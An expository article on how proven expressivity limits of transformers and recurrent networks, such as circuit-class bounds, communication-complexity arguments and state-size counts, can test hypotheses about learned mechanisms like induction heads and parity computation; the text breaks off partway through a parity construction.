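# Using Proven Limits on Neural Architectures to Test Hypotheses About Learned Mechanisms

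## How a limit on an architecture counts for or against a mechanism

The expressive power of a neural network architecture is the set of functions that networks of that kind can compute under some choice of weights. Theorists study it by proof, without needing a trained network. Interpretability researchers study a trained network to find its mechanism, the algorithm it runs to get from input to output. Several algorithms can compute the same function, so a network's correct answers do not show which one it runs. A proof about the architecture can rule out some of these algorithms by showing that the architecture cannot implement them.

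A limit is a proof that no network of a stated kind, within stated resources, computes a given function. A construction gives explicit weights, or a recipe for them, with which a network of a stated kind computes the function. Papers usually call these results upper and lower bounds, but use the terms in opposite senses. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) uses "upper bound" for what transformers cannot do, while *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) uses "lower bound" for proofs that a network below a certain size must fail.

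### The transformer and its fixed depth

Nearly all current large language models are transformers. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, describe the architecture in the form theorists use. Text enters as a string of n tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. The input layer turns each token into a vector by adding a vector for the token's identity to one for its position. Every later layer turns n vectors into n vectors in two stages.

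The attention stage moves information between positions. Each position computes three vectors, called a query, a key and a value, by multiplying its current vector by learned matrices. The score between positions i and j is the dot product of i's query with j's key, up to a scaling factor. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, with each weight proportional to the exponential of its score. Position i then receives the weighted sum of the values. In a language model, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. A layer usually runs several of these computations in parallel, called heads. The feed-forward stage then applies one small network to each position separately, so it can do arithmetic or logic on the information attention has moved there but can't move information between positions itself.

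The designer fixes the number of layers in advance, so a longer input gives the network more positions to process in parallel but no more sequential steps. A forward pass is one run from the input through all the layers to one output token. To write text, the model appends each new token to its input and runs again. This is how chain of thought (text a model writes before its answer) lets a computation continue past a single pass.

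### Three circuit classes

Certain Boolean circuits also compute in a fixed number of parallel steps, and complexity theorists have studied them for decades. A circuit is a network of logic gates that takes a fixed number of bits, so a problem with inputs of every length needs a family of circuits, one per length. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Three classes of problem matter here, and in all of them the number of gates may grow only polynomially with input length.

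- AC0 allows constant depth and AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs. One AC0 problem is whether a bit string contains two 1s in a row: an AND gate checks each neighbouring pair, and a single OR gate collects the results.
- TC0 adds majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Majority itself is the standard example. No AC0 family computes it, a textbook fact that *Hardness of "Infinite Energy" Puzzles* (2026) uses to show that TC0 is strictly larger than AC0.
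- NC1 allows depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length but gives each gate only two inputs. An example is the word problem for five objects: given n reshufflings of five objects, find their combined effect. Combining neighbours in pairs halves the list each round, so about log₂ n rounds finish the job. Barrington proved in 1989 that this problem is complete for NC1, as *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) recounts, which means that every other problem in NC1 reduces to it.

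Everything in TC0 is also in NC1. Most theorists believe that the converse is false, and much of the theory of transformers depends on that belief. The question was still open in November 2026, although AI systems had settled several other old questions in complexity theory that year. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) lists the strict inclusion of TC0 in logarithmic space as conjectured but unproved. A proof that TC0 differs from NC1 would also have proved that inclusion strict, because NC1 lies between the two classes. *A Circuit Complexity Trichotomy For Regular Languages* (2026) likewise discusses a separation of TC0 from NC1 only as something that might be found. Anthropic's November 2026 proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, does not carry over to this question. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), wrote that the proof supplies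 no technique strong enough to separate the traditional classes.

### Why a transformer's forward pass stays inside TC0

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that TC0 circuits can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers and log precision. Log precision means that the number of bits in each internal number is proportional to the logarithm of the input length n. This is a compromise between unlimited and constant precision. With unlimited precision, a single number could encode the whole input, which makes the theoretical model far stronger than any real one. With constant precision, an attention head that spreads its weight evenly over a long enough input gives each token a weight of 1/n, which rounds to zero. A logarithmic number of bits is just enough to identify any position in the input.

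The result holds because a circuit can compute each layer in constant depth, and therefore a fixed number of layers in constant depth too. An operation on two numbers of log₂ n bits each, such as multiplication, has only n² possible inputs, so a circuit can store the full table of answers with polynomially many gates and look up the right one in constant depth. At n = 1,024, the numbers have 10 bits and the table has about a million rows. Such tables cover the multiplications, exponentials and divisions inside a layer. They don't cover the sums in attention, which run over all n positions, but majority gates can add n short numbers in constant depth.

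If TC0 and NC1 differ, no such transformer solves the five-object word problem at every length in one forward pass. Merrill and Sabharwal list other problems that these transformers cannot solve, each under its own assumption. The transformers cannot solve systems of linear equations if TC0 differs from P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, and cannot decide whether logical formulas are satisfiable if TC0 differs from NP.

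### Excluding a mechanism by counting bits

The most direct use of a limit is to exclude a mechanism. If no network of a given kind can compute a function, then no network of that kind runs an algorithm that computes it, and we can rule out every such algorithm as a hypothesis.

Copying a string is a simple example. A recurrent network reads its input one token at a time and carries forward a state of fixed size, so anything it later outputs about the input must come from that state. Suppose the state consists of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits. A letter drawn at random from an alphabet of 26 carries log₂ 26, or about 4.7, bits. The state can therefore store at most about 13,900 random letters, and beyond that length no training method can produce a network that stores the string in its state and reproduces it exactly.

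Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, derive a minimum error rate from this limit. After the input ends, the state determines everything the network writes, so a network with |S| possible states can write at most |S| different copies. There are D^L strings of length L over D symbols, so the network can copy at most a fraction |S|/D^L of them correctly. For the state above, the bound permits perfect copying at 13,942 letters, but only about one string in five at 13,943 and fewer than one in twenty trillion at 13,952. The bound holds for any number of weights and any amount of time per update. Adding weights doesn't help because they are the same for every input and so cannot store a particular one.

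Recalling a single symbol can take as much memory as recalling all of them. In the index lookup task of Bhattamishra and colleagues, a network reads N symbols and then a position, and must output the symbol at that position. In their proof, Alice runs the network over the N symbols and sends Bob only the final state. Bob then feeds in the position and reads off the answer. Since Bob may choose any position, the state must contain enough information to recover every symbol. If the state is stored as 16-bit numbers, it needs at least N/16 of them, so the same 4,096 numbers can handle at most 65,536 binary symbols.

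This sort of exclusion applies only to exact computation and doesn't establish what the network does instead. If the network above had to copy 20,000 random letters, it could store roughly the first 13,900, or the last 13,900, and guess the rest. Either strategy would get about 71% of the letters right. It could also sort the alphabet into nine groups, store only the group of each letter (about 3.2 bits, which fits), and guess within the group, which would get about 35% right. All three strategies would almost never copy a whole string correctly, and all are consistent with the theorem. Only evidence from the network itself can distinguish between these mechanisms. Likewise, a network that cannot compute some other function exactly may still have a shortcut that works on most inputs, or on short ones.

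### Requiring a resource, and supplying a candidate

Some limits are useful mainly for showing what a network needs in order to succeed. Bhattamishra and colleagues studied the task of deciding whether two strings are equal. They showed that if two parties each hold part of the input to a one-layer transformer, they can compute its output by exchanging their shares of the attention sums, using 3m(p + log N)H bits, where m is the width, p the precision, H the number of heads and N the input length. Comparing two strings with certainty requires the parties to exchange about as many bits as one string contains. For a layer with width 64, 8 heads and 16-bit numbers, the exchange takes only about 51,000 bits at the relevant length, so the layer cannot compare two strings of 65,536 bits. In general, a one-layer transformer must grow in proportion to the length of the strings, whereas a two-layer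 transformer needs to grow only with the logarithm of that length.

Now suppose a small transformer does compare long strings correctly. Any hypothesis that places the whole comparison in one attention step is wrong, and some intermediate result must pass from one layer to a later one. So a researcher has reason to look for that result, although the limit does not show what it is.

A construction helps in a different way, by giving researchers a candidate mechanism to look for. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collects dozens of constructions and presents them partly as mechanisms that transformers might implement. One example is index lookup, which a single attention layer can do. In the version by Bhattamishra and colleagues, each position gets its own vector, nearly at right angles to the others. The dot product of a vector with itself is at least 3/4, and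 with any other at most 1/4. The number of dimensions needed to fit N such vectors grows only with log N. The query is the requested position's vector times a constant η. The right position then scores at least 3η/4 and every other position at most η/4, so softmax puts at least 1/(1 + N·e^(−η/2)) of its weight on the right one. For N = 1,000 and η = 16, this bound is about three quarters, and a feed-forward layer can remove the error caused by the remaining weight.

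To test for this candidate in a trained network, a researcher can check whether the position vectors are nearly orthogonal and whether some head concentrates its weight on the requested position. But giving every position its own dimension also works, though it requires a much wider network, and training may find a third mechanism that nobody has described. A construction proves that at least one mechanism exists within the architecture, but it doesn't show that a given network uses that mechanism.

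### How a limit can fail to apply to a real model

Input length is the most common problem. Limits that go through circuit classes describe behavior as inputs grow without bound, and Merrill and Sabharwal caution that a transformer may easily solve the hard problems when inputs are short. In the five-object word problem, for example, a model that carried out one round of pairwise combination per layer would handle 1,024 reshufflings with ten layers and about a billion with thirty. The limit still holds, but it has no bearing on such a model at any input length it will receive. However, Strobl and colleagues point out that practical context lengths keep growing and that some theoretical difficulties appear even on short inputs. For example, transformers fail to learn parity (whether a string has an odd number of 1s) on strings of 2 to 50 bits.

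Limits with explicit numbers, such as the bit count for recurrent states, avoid much of this trouble, and transformers have them too. *The Expressivity Limits of Transformers* proves that the maximum length of the sequences a model can produce in response to some prompt grows only linearly with the length of the prompt, and that past a threshold the share of sequences it can produce falls exponentially. Experiments on the Pythia, Llama and Qwen model families confirmed the linear growth and found the theoretical upper bound to be tight.

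Many limits also concern exact answers on every input. Such a theorem holds even if a model fails on only one string of each length, and that string may be one no user would type. A model that is right 99% of the time therefore does not contradict it. The copying theorem is stronger than most in this respect because it bounds the average error over random strings. But English text is far more predictable than random letters, so a recurrent network that compresses well could hold many more than 13,900 letters of it.

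A proof may assume different arithmetic from the model's. Real models use a constant 16 or 32 bits per number, which is less than log precision allows on long enough inputs but can be more on short ones. Other proofs give networks exact real numbers, which is more precision than any real model has. Strobl and colleagues note that this assumption made recurrent networks look stronger in theory than they are in practice.

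Proofs also often replace softmax attention with hard attention, in which only the highest-scoring positions count. Unique-hard attention gives all the weight to a single position, while average-hard attention splits it equally among tied positions. Only softmax is in wide use, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta. The choice can reverse a conclusion. Earlier proofs, which Merrill and Sabharwal summarise, place hard-attention transformers inside AC0, where majority is impossible. Yet a softmax head that gives every position the same score returns the average of the bits, and the feed-forward stage only has to compare that average with one half. Yang and colleagues list this uniform average as available to softmax and average-hard attention, and omit unique-hard attention. Applying the AC0 limit to a real model would therefore exclude a mechanism that one layer can run.

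Some limits rest on a conjecture. The exponential time hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, needs time exponential in the number of variables. For over twenty years, researchers derived other hardness results from it. In October 2026, OpenAI proved it false with an algorithm that Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes, and the results that assumed it lost their support. The exclusion of the five-object word problem faces the same risk while TC0 ≠ NC1 remains unproved. The bit count for copying and the exclusion of majority from AC0 assume no conjecture.

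Most of these theorems cover a single forward pass. Merrill and Sabharwal state that a model that conditions on its own earlier output falls outside their setup, so their result does not restrict what a model can do by writing out intermediate steps.

### What a network can represent and what it learns

Constructions also have a weakness, because training may never find suitable weights even when they exist. The copying experiments of Jelassi and colleagues are relevant here because they compare a construction and a limit with networks trained on the same task.

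The construction is a two-layer transformer that copies its input one token at a time. It takes the last n tokens it has written, finds where they occur in the input, and outputs the token that follows. This works whenever no run of n tokens occurs twice in the input. In a random string of length L over D symbols, the chance of a repeat is below L²/Dⁿ, which is less than one in 200,000 for 1,000 letters and n = 8. The limit on recurrent states doesn't apply to the transformer because it keeps a vector for every earlier token, so its memory grows with its input.

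The team then trained transformers and Mamba, a recent recurrent design, at about 160 million parameters each. They also trained an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, at about 40 million parameters, the largest they managed to train. On strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best recurrent model, and the LSTM never learned the task at that length. In another test, the team trained all the models on strings of up to 50 tokens until they were perfect, then tested them on strings of up to 1,000. Whole-string accuracy for Mamba and the LSTM fell to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded the training length, while the transformers' accuracy declined much more gradually. Among models already trained on ordinary text, Pythia transformers beat Mamba models of similar size at retrieving a number from a phone book in the prompt, even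 though the Mamba models were better at predicting text in general.

These results are in the direction the theory predicts, but the limit on state size cannot explain the results of the test on longer strings. A thousand random letters come to 4,700 bits, which 300 numbers at 16 bits would hold, and networks of this size have much larger states. The limit would prevent copying only on far longer inputs. Mamba and the LSTM had enough memory to copy the test strings but did not learn a procedure that used it. Jelassi and colleagues note that a recurrent model able to fit the input in memory may still not learn to do so.

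One experiment on the transformers went beyond measuring accuracy. If a trained model finds its place by matching recent tokens, it should make errors when the string contains the same run of tokens twice, because the recent tokens then match more than one place. The team tested strings with duplicated runs, and copying did fail once the duplicated run was long enough. An algorithm that kept count of its position would not have failed on these strings. This is decent evidence for the matching mechanism, though it comes only from outputs, and other algorithms that depend on local context might fail in the same way.

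### Probing and activation patching

Researchers test a candidate mechanism more closely by examining activations, the numbers a network computes as it runs. Two methods are common, and they test different things.

Probing tests whether a network's activations contain particular information. The researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the activations at one layer and position, and labels each recording with a quantity that the candidate mechanism would have to compute. For the copying transformer, this might be the letter that follows the matched run. The researcher then trains a small classifier, usually a linear one, to predict the label from the activations, and scores it on new inputs. High accuracy shows that the information is present and easy to read out, but not that the network uses it. A powerful classifier may also compute the quantity itself from simpler information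 in the activations, so careful researchers compare its score with that of a probe on an untrained network. A low score does not show that the information is absent, since the network may encode it in a way that the probe cannot read.

A researcher can use a limit to predict what probing will not find. In the earlier example, if 20,000 separate probes each recovered one letter perfectly from the recurrent state, the state would contain 94,000 bits, but it has room for only 65,536. Some of the probes must therefore fail. Which ones fail would help distinguish a network that stores the beginning of the string from one that stores the end, or one that stores every letter coarsely.

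Activation patching tests whether an activation affects the output. The researcher picks two inputs with different correct answers, such as two strings that are identical except that "qrs" is followed by "t" in one and "v" in the other. The researcher runs the network on the first string and saves the output of one attention head, then runs the network on the second string with the saved value in place of that head's own output. If the network, having just written "qrs", now continues with "t" instead of "v", the head's output carries the information that distinguishes the two answers.

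Patching a head gives causal evidence, which probing cannot, but only about that head and the pair of inputs tested. It can show that the head matters but not how the head computed its value, and several algorithms may pass their answer through the same head. When a patch changes nothing, the head may be irrelevant, or another component may supply the same information and mask the effect. Patching also mixes activations from two runs. If the network never produces that mixture on a natural input, its response can be a poor guide to how it normally works. Researchers therefore patch many components over many pairs of inputs, and choose pairs on which the rival mechanisms would produce different outputs.

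## Induction heads: why copying after an earlier match takes two layers

The copying transformers in the last section seemed to find their place by matching recent tokens against earlier ones. Induction is the simplest form of this matching. After a sequence such as "A B … A", the network should predict "B", whatever tokens A and B are. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) defines the correct output at every position as the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a special symbol if the current token is new. In "the cat sat on the", the correct output at the last word is "cat".

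Trained transformers usually do this with two attention heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head makes each position attend to the one before it and copies that token's identity into the current position's vector. The vector at "cat" then encodes both "cat" and the preceding token, "the". In the later layer, the induction head forms its query from the current token and its keys from the copied identities. The query at the final "the" best matches the key at "cat", so the head attends there and copies "cat" to the output.

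*Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) gives explicit weights for this circuit with one head per layer. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two such layers can approximate induction without a feed-forward stage, and that the approximation is no harder for longer sequences.

### How researchers found the circuit

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) found the circuit by reading weights. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, they studied transformers without feed-forward stages, so they could multiply out the weight matrices and see what each head does to each token. A one-layer model of this kind was a table of token pairs plus a large set of rules of the form "if A occurred earlier and the current token is B, make C more likely". Many of these rules were crude copying. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads mostly raised the probability of whatever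 token they attended to, and they attended to tokens that could plausibly come next.

Such a head can't treat the three tokens jointly, because its attention depends on A and B while its effect on the output depends on A and C. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also do so for "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

In a two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found second-layer heads whose keys drew on the output of one first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token. They proposed the search-and-copy circuit as the explanation and tested it on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Statistics about which token usually follows another don't help with such a sequence, but the heads still attended to the right places. The weights also had the form the algorithm requires, with one matrix matching tokens to themselves and another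 copying them.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) extended the study to 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters. It measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This gap jumped from under 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction error) to about 0.4 early in training, and induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models showed neither change. Deleting induction heads from small models without feed-forward stages removed almost all of the gap. The paper reports no deletion experiments on the largest models, so the evidence there is mostly correlational. The circuit has since become a standard worked example, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a case study in three chapters.

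Olsson and colleagues also explained informally why one layer should not be enough. An attention score depends only on the two positions involved. For a head to attend to "cat" because "the" comes before it, the key at "cat" must contain information about "the", and a head in an earlier layer has to put it there.

### The INDEX argument

Sanford and colleagues published the proof in August 2024, more than two and a half years after the discovery. It uses the same kind of game between Alice and Bob that gave the limit on recurrent networks. In this game, called INDEX, Alice holds k bits, f₁ to f_k, and Bob holds a number i between 1 and k. Alice sends Bob one message without knowing i, and Bob must then give the value of f_i. Since Bob could hold any i, the message must again encode every bit, so it must be at least k bits long.

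Now suppose that some one-layer transformer solves induction over the three symbols 0, 1 and "?". Alice and Bob use it to play the game on an input of n = 2k + 1 tokens. Alice's bits go in the even positions. Bob fills the odd positions with 0s, except that he puts a "?" just before bit i. The last token is always "?". If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob's number is 2, the input reads

0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?

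The only earlier "?" comes just before f₂, so the correct induction output at the last position is f₂, which is 0. Bob therefore wins if he can work out the network's output at that position.

Each head's output at the last position is a softmax average, whose numerator and denominator are both sums over all positions. Each sum splits into a part from Alice's positions, a part from Bob's and a part from the final "?", which both players know. In a first layer, the key and value at a position depend only on the token there and the position number, so Alice can compute her part without knowing where Bob put his "?". For a head of dimension m, she sends the m numbers that make up the weighted average over her own positions, plus the logarithm of her part of the denominator. Bob combines these with his own part to get the head's output. They repeat this for every head, and Bob then runs the rest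 of the network, which uses only the last position.

If the network works at p bits of precision, Alice needs only 3p bits for each rounded number, so her message for h heads is about 3p(m + 1)h bits long. The message must contain at least k = (n − 1)/2 bits, so the product of heads, dimension and precision in a one-layer transformer must grow at least in proportion to the input length. A two-layer transformer needs only a constant number of heads, a constant dimension, and precision that grows with log n.

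The limit doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture. It holds even if the queries, keys and values are arbitrary functions of token and position, and even if an arbitrary function follows the attention stage, so even an enormous feed-forward stage doesn't get around it.

The argument fails with a second layer because a second-layer key at one of Alice's positions can contain the preceding token, which Bob holds. Alice then can't compute her part of the sums without knowing i. The previous-token head performs this same transfer of information, from each token to the next position.

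But another circuit also satisfies the limit, and Olsson and colleagues report evidence of it in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. In this circuit, the earlier head attends to previous copies of the current token and retrieves their positions. The later head shifts those positions forward by one and attends there. The models that Olsson and colleagues trained can't use this circuit because they handle position differently. Since both circuits use two layers, the theorem alone gives no reason to expect one over the other.

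### Where the limit starts to apply

The small models in the study by Olsson and colleagues have 12 heads per layer with 64 dimensions each. At 16 bits of precision, the product of heads, dimension and precision is 12 × 64 × 16 = 12,288. Alice's message comes to 37,440 bits, so the theorem excludes nothing until the input is longer than about 75,000 tokens. These models read at most 8,192. (The theorem's m is strictly the width of the whole vector, 768 here, which would push the threshold higher still. But each head's output passes through only 64 numbers, so Alice can send those instead.)

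A larger vocabulary makes the limit tighter. With three symbols, each of Alice's tokens carries one bit, whereas a token from these models' vocabulary of 65,536 carries about 16. With these tokens, the same argument lowers the threshold to around 4,700, which is within the models' range. But one-layer models already fall behind within the first 500 tokens, where the limit does not constrain them.

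At 500 tokens, the theorem doesn't rule out a quite different one-layer strategy. The input takes 8,000 bits at 16 bits per token, which is less than 12,288, so the heads could in principle pack a record of all of it into the last position's vector. A very large feed-forward stage could then search that record. Nobody would expect a trained network to do this.

The informal argument about keys is more useful here. It rules out less, since it covers only the search-and-copy mechanism, but it applies to a single layer of any width and precision. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that "B" and the second "A" start with no information in common, so no score computed from those two alone can show that they belong together.

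*The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye, 2026) proves lower bounds on the number of heads that hold even at unlimited width and precision. For a chain of several lookups, each starting from the result of the last, a one-layer model needs at least as many heads as lookups. Plain induction is a single lookup, so the bound requires only one head and does not rule out a one-layer solution.

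So a one-layer solution may exist at practical lengths, but training may not find it. Bietti and colleagues tested this on sequences of characters generated from the letter-pair statistics of Shakespeare. In each sequence, each of a few trigger characters was always followed by a particular output character. The output characters were chosen anew for each sequence, so a model could learn the pairings only from the sequence itself. After a trigger's first appearance, a two-layer transformer predicted its output character with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in every sequence and 95% when they varied. A one-layer transformer reached around 55%.

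Bietti and colleagues suggest that a single attention layer has difficulty with three-way interactions, the same defect Elhage and colleagues had found in "keep … in bay". The 55% score is well above blind guessing. Crude copying of earlier characters could plausibly account for some of it, though the experiment did not include an examination of the one-layer model's internals to check this.

With two layers, training finds the circuit by a fairly simple route. Muşat and colleagues analysed a simplified two-layer transformer that must recall the label paired with an item earlier in the input. Under idealised assumptions (all weights start at zero, and each step averages over the whole data distribution), they proved that the weights can vary along only 19 directions, whatever the model's size. In experiments, only three of these mattered at the end. One makes each label attend to the item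 before it, one makes the final item attend to the label whose stored item matches, and one outputs that label. The three always appear in the same order, and the time they take to appear grows with the square of the input length. The analysis does not cover one-layer training.

### The smeared-key experiment

If small one-layer models fail because a first-layer key lacks the previous token, then supplying the previous token should repair them, and the repair shouldn't require a larger model. Olsson and colleagues tested this with a modification they call smeared keys. Each head gets one extra trainable number, which sets a mixing weight s between 0 and 1. The key at position j becomes

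s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1).

When s is near 0, the key at "cat" is nearly the same as the original key for "the". A query from a later "the" then matches the key at "cat", and the head copies the value there, which the modification does not change. This lets one head in one layer do the copying that previously took two layers.

The team predicted that one-layer models with smeared keys would show the jump in in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack, and they did. In two-layer models with smeared keys, the jump came earlier in training than in ordinary two-layer models.

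This is good evidence about the cause because the change is narrow. The modified layer has the same 12 heads, 64 dimensions and precision, plus 12 extra numbers. The product of heads, dimension and precision is still 12,288, so a shortage of that capacity can't be what limited the ordinary one-layer model. The INDEX argument doesn't cover the modified layer because Alice's keys now include Bob's tokens.

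The measurement captured general improvement over the course of a text, and induction is only one possible source of that improvement. Olsson and colleagues also warn against drawing strong conclusions about large models, which may have other mechanisms as well.

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, address the first reservation by measuring induction directly. They cite the one-layer limit and ask what small change to attention would let a single layer avoid it. They let each head mix the previous position into both its keys and its values, which adds four parameters per head. They prove that one such layer with a single head can represent an idealised induction head exactly.

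They then trained models of about 20 million parameters on random sequences from an 8,000-token vocabulary, in which a repeated token always had the same successor. An ordinary one-layer model did poorly. An ordinary two-layer model and a one-layer model with shifting both learned the task perfectly, and the one with shifting learned it much faster. Going from two ordinary layers to four did not speed up learning. Shifting made no difference on a different task, memorising which token follows a given pair, which suggests that it helps specifically with induction. The limit helped the designers identify which obstacle to remove, although models of this size fail well before the limit applies.

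### Longer matches: three layers or two

A single matching token predicts the next one only weakly, and a longer match usually does better. Theorists study this with Markov chains of order k, in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend on the previous k symbols. Each sequence comes from a freshly drawn random chain, so the network has to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself. The best method is essentially to find every earlier place where the last k symbols occurred and count what came next. With k = 1, this is induction with an average over all earlier matches instead of the latest one. An attention head that singles out the places where all k symbols match is called an order-k induction head.

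The obvious circuit for a Markov chain of order k has two layers, with k heads in the first, each looking back a different distance. Earlier experiments had suggested that two-layer models need about k heads. But when Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) trained models for longer in *Transformers on Markov Data*, one head per layer was enough for two-layer models to learn chains of order 4 and for three-layer models to learn chains of order 8, the highest order they tried.

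Their theory suggested three layers. It included a construction with three layers and one head per layer that works for any order. It also included a limit for models with one head per layer, under which two layers can't form an order-k induction head once k reaches 4, and three layers can't once k reaches 6. But the trained models had already passed both thresholds.

The limit didn't apply to the trained models because they broke the first of its two assumptions. The first is that the transformer has only attention, with no feed-forward stages or layer normalisation (a step that rescales each vector to a standard size). The second is that in every layer except the last, the attention pattern depends only on positions and not on the tokens. Rajaraman and colleagues had some evidence for the second assumption, because the first layer of a model trained on order-1 chains attended to the previous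 symbol almost regardless of the input. But the models trained on order-4 and order-8 chains had feed-forward stages and normalisation, and the researchers credit these parts with getting the models past the limit.

The paper also proves a limit for a single layer that allows for both of those parts. Like the INDEX bound, this limit matters only for long inputs. With 12 heads, a width of 768 and 16-bit precision, it rules out nothing on inputs shorter than about 38,000 symbols.

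The three-layer construction stores the last k symbols in one vector by adding them up with weights that double from one symbol to the next. Different contexts give different vectors for the same reason that different binary numbers have different digits. The first two layers each compute one of the two vectors that the third layer compares. The vector at the end of the sequence stores the last k symbols, including the current one. The vector at each candidate position stores the k symbols before that position and excludes the symbol there, since that is the one to be copied.

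*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) removes the extra layer by computing both records in the first layer with two heads. It then drops the second head, because the feed-forward stage can derive one record from the other. This one-head version uses powers of three as weights. For k = 2 and the sequence "B A C", the first-layer head at C computes the record of the two symbols before it, 3A + 9B. The oldest symbol always outweighs all the others together, so the feed-forward stage can pick it out with a threshold. It subtracts 9B and adds the current symbol with weight 1, which gives C + 3A, the record that includes C.

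At another position, the two preceding symbols were A and then C, so the first-layer record is 3C + 9A, which is three times C + 3A. Normalisation removes the factor of three, so the two vectors are identical and their dot product is as large as it can be. The second layer therefore attends to that position and copies the symbol there.

This construction breaks only the first of the two assumptions behind the 2024 limit. Its first-layer attention still depends only on position, but it adds non-linear computation between the attention layers, which is enough to reduce the depth to two for every order. A researcher who had applied the attention-only limit to ordinary transformers would have ruled out a two-layer circuit that they can implement. The three-layer construction had shown only that three layers are enough.

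Some evidence suggests that trained networks use something like the two-layer circuit. In a two-layer, single-head model trained on chains of order 3, the first layer's attention rose steadily from the most recent of the three preceding positions to the oldest, then fell to zero beyond it, as the construction requires. The second layer attended to roughly the positions that a counting method would use. But attention patterns can't show whether the feed-forward stage rebuilds the second record. Probing for that record just after the feed-forward stage would test this more directly, preferably on chains of order 4 rather than 3, because the attention-only limit on two layers begins at order 4.

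The construction also becomes implausible at high orders, because at order k it needs about k bits of precision on top of the logarithm of the sequence length. At order 20, the oldest symbol has over a billion times the weight of the newest, and no 16-bit number can hold the sum of the two without losing the smaller. The paper proves that training finds the circuit only for chains of order 1, in a simplified model that assumes the feed-forward stage is already correct. For higher orders, the evidence is still experimental.

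## Parity: what transformers can represent and what training finds

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. A recurrent network can compute it with one bit of memory, by flipping that bit whenever it reads a 1. Transformers, as noted earlier, fail to learn it even on strings of 2 to 50 bits. Limits on which weights training can reach explain this failure better than limits on what transformers can represent. A proof about representation at first seemed to explain it, but that explanation turned out to be wrong for the softmax attention that real models use.

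Parity is unusually sensitive to changes in its input. A function's sensitivity at a given string is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped one at a time, and its average sensitivity is the mean over all strings of length n. Parity has an average sensitivity of n, the highest possible value, because every flip changes the answer. Majority's average sensitivity grows only roughly as √n (it is about 8 for strings of 101 bits), because a flip matters only when the 1s and 0s are almost balanced. A function that returns the first bit has an average sensitivity of 1 at every length.

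### Hahn's limits for hard and softmax attention

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proves that transformers with unique-hard attention, where each head reads a single position, cannot compute parity. The proof fixes a small share of the input bits, say 1%, choosing bits and values that get the highest attention scores from many heads. Those heads then read the fixed bits whatever the rest of the string contains, so each first-layer activation depends on only a few of the remaining free bits. Repeating this for each layer makes the output depend on at most c free bits, where c does not grow with the length of the string, so a long enough string has a free bit that does not affect the output. Flipping that bit changes the parity but not the output, so the network gets one of the two strings wrong.

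The proof holds for any width, precision or feed-forward stage, but it doesn't extend to every function. A hard-attention transformer can decide whether a string consists entirely of 1s, because it only has to look for a 0.

The argument for softmax attention is different. Suppose a head spreads its weight evenly over a string of n bits with k ones, so that its output is k/n. Changing one 0 to a 1 raises the output by 1/n, which is 0.01 for 100 bits and 0.0001 for 10,000 bits. Each such change reverses the correct answer, so the later layers have to produce opposite outputs for k/n and (k + 1)/n. But layers with fixed weights can magnify a difference only by a bounded factor, so the two outputs get closer as n grows. Hahn proved that in softmax transformers generally, changing one earlier symbol changes the final activation by at most a constant divided by n.

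This result limits a network's confidence, but a network with little confidence can still classify every string correctly, for example by giving odd strings a probability of 0.5001 and even strings 0.4999. Hahn therefore proved only that the network's cross-entropy (the usual training loss) approaches the level of guessing. Hahn noted that a proof that softmax transformers cannot evaluate logical formulas accurately would settle a long-open problem in circuit complexity.

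The paper's summary made a broader claim, that self-attention cannot model languages like parity unless the number of layers or heads grows with the input. Parity is in TC0, so the TC0 limit does not support this claim as an explanation of the training failures, although it is easy to read as one. A circuit can compute parity by testing, for every odd j, whether the string has at least j ones but fewer than j + 1, and then joining the tests with an OR gate.

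### A transformer that computes parity exactly

*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) gives explicit weights for a two-layer softmax transformer that computes parity. The transformer produces its answer at an extra token in position 0, which counts toward the input length n. The vector for position i contains i/n and cos(iπ), which is +1 at even positions and −1 at odd ones. The computation has three steps.

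1. A first-layer head attends evenly to all positions, so every position receives k/n.
2. The feed-forward stage at position i compares k/n with i/n. It computes max(0, k − i − 1) − 2·max(0, k − i) + max(0, k − i + 1), all divided by n. The result is 1/n if i = k and zero everywhere else, so position k alone carries a mark.
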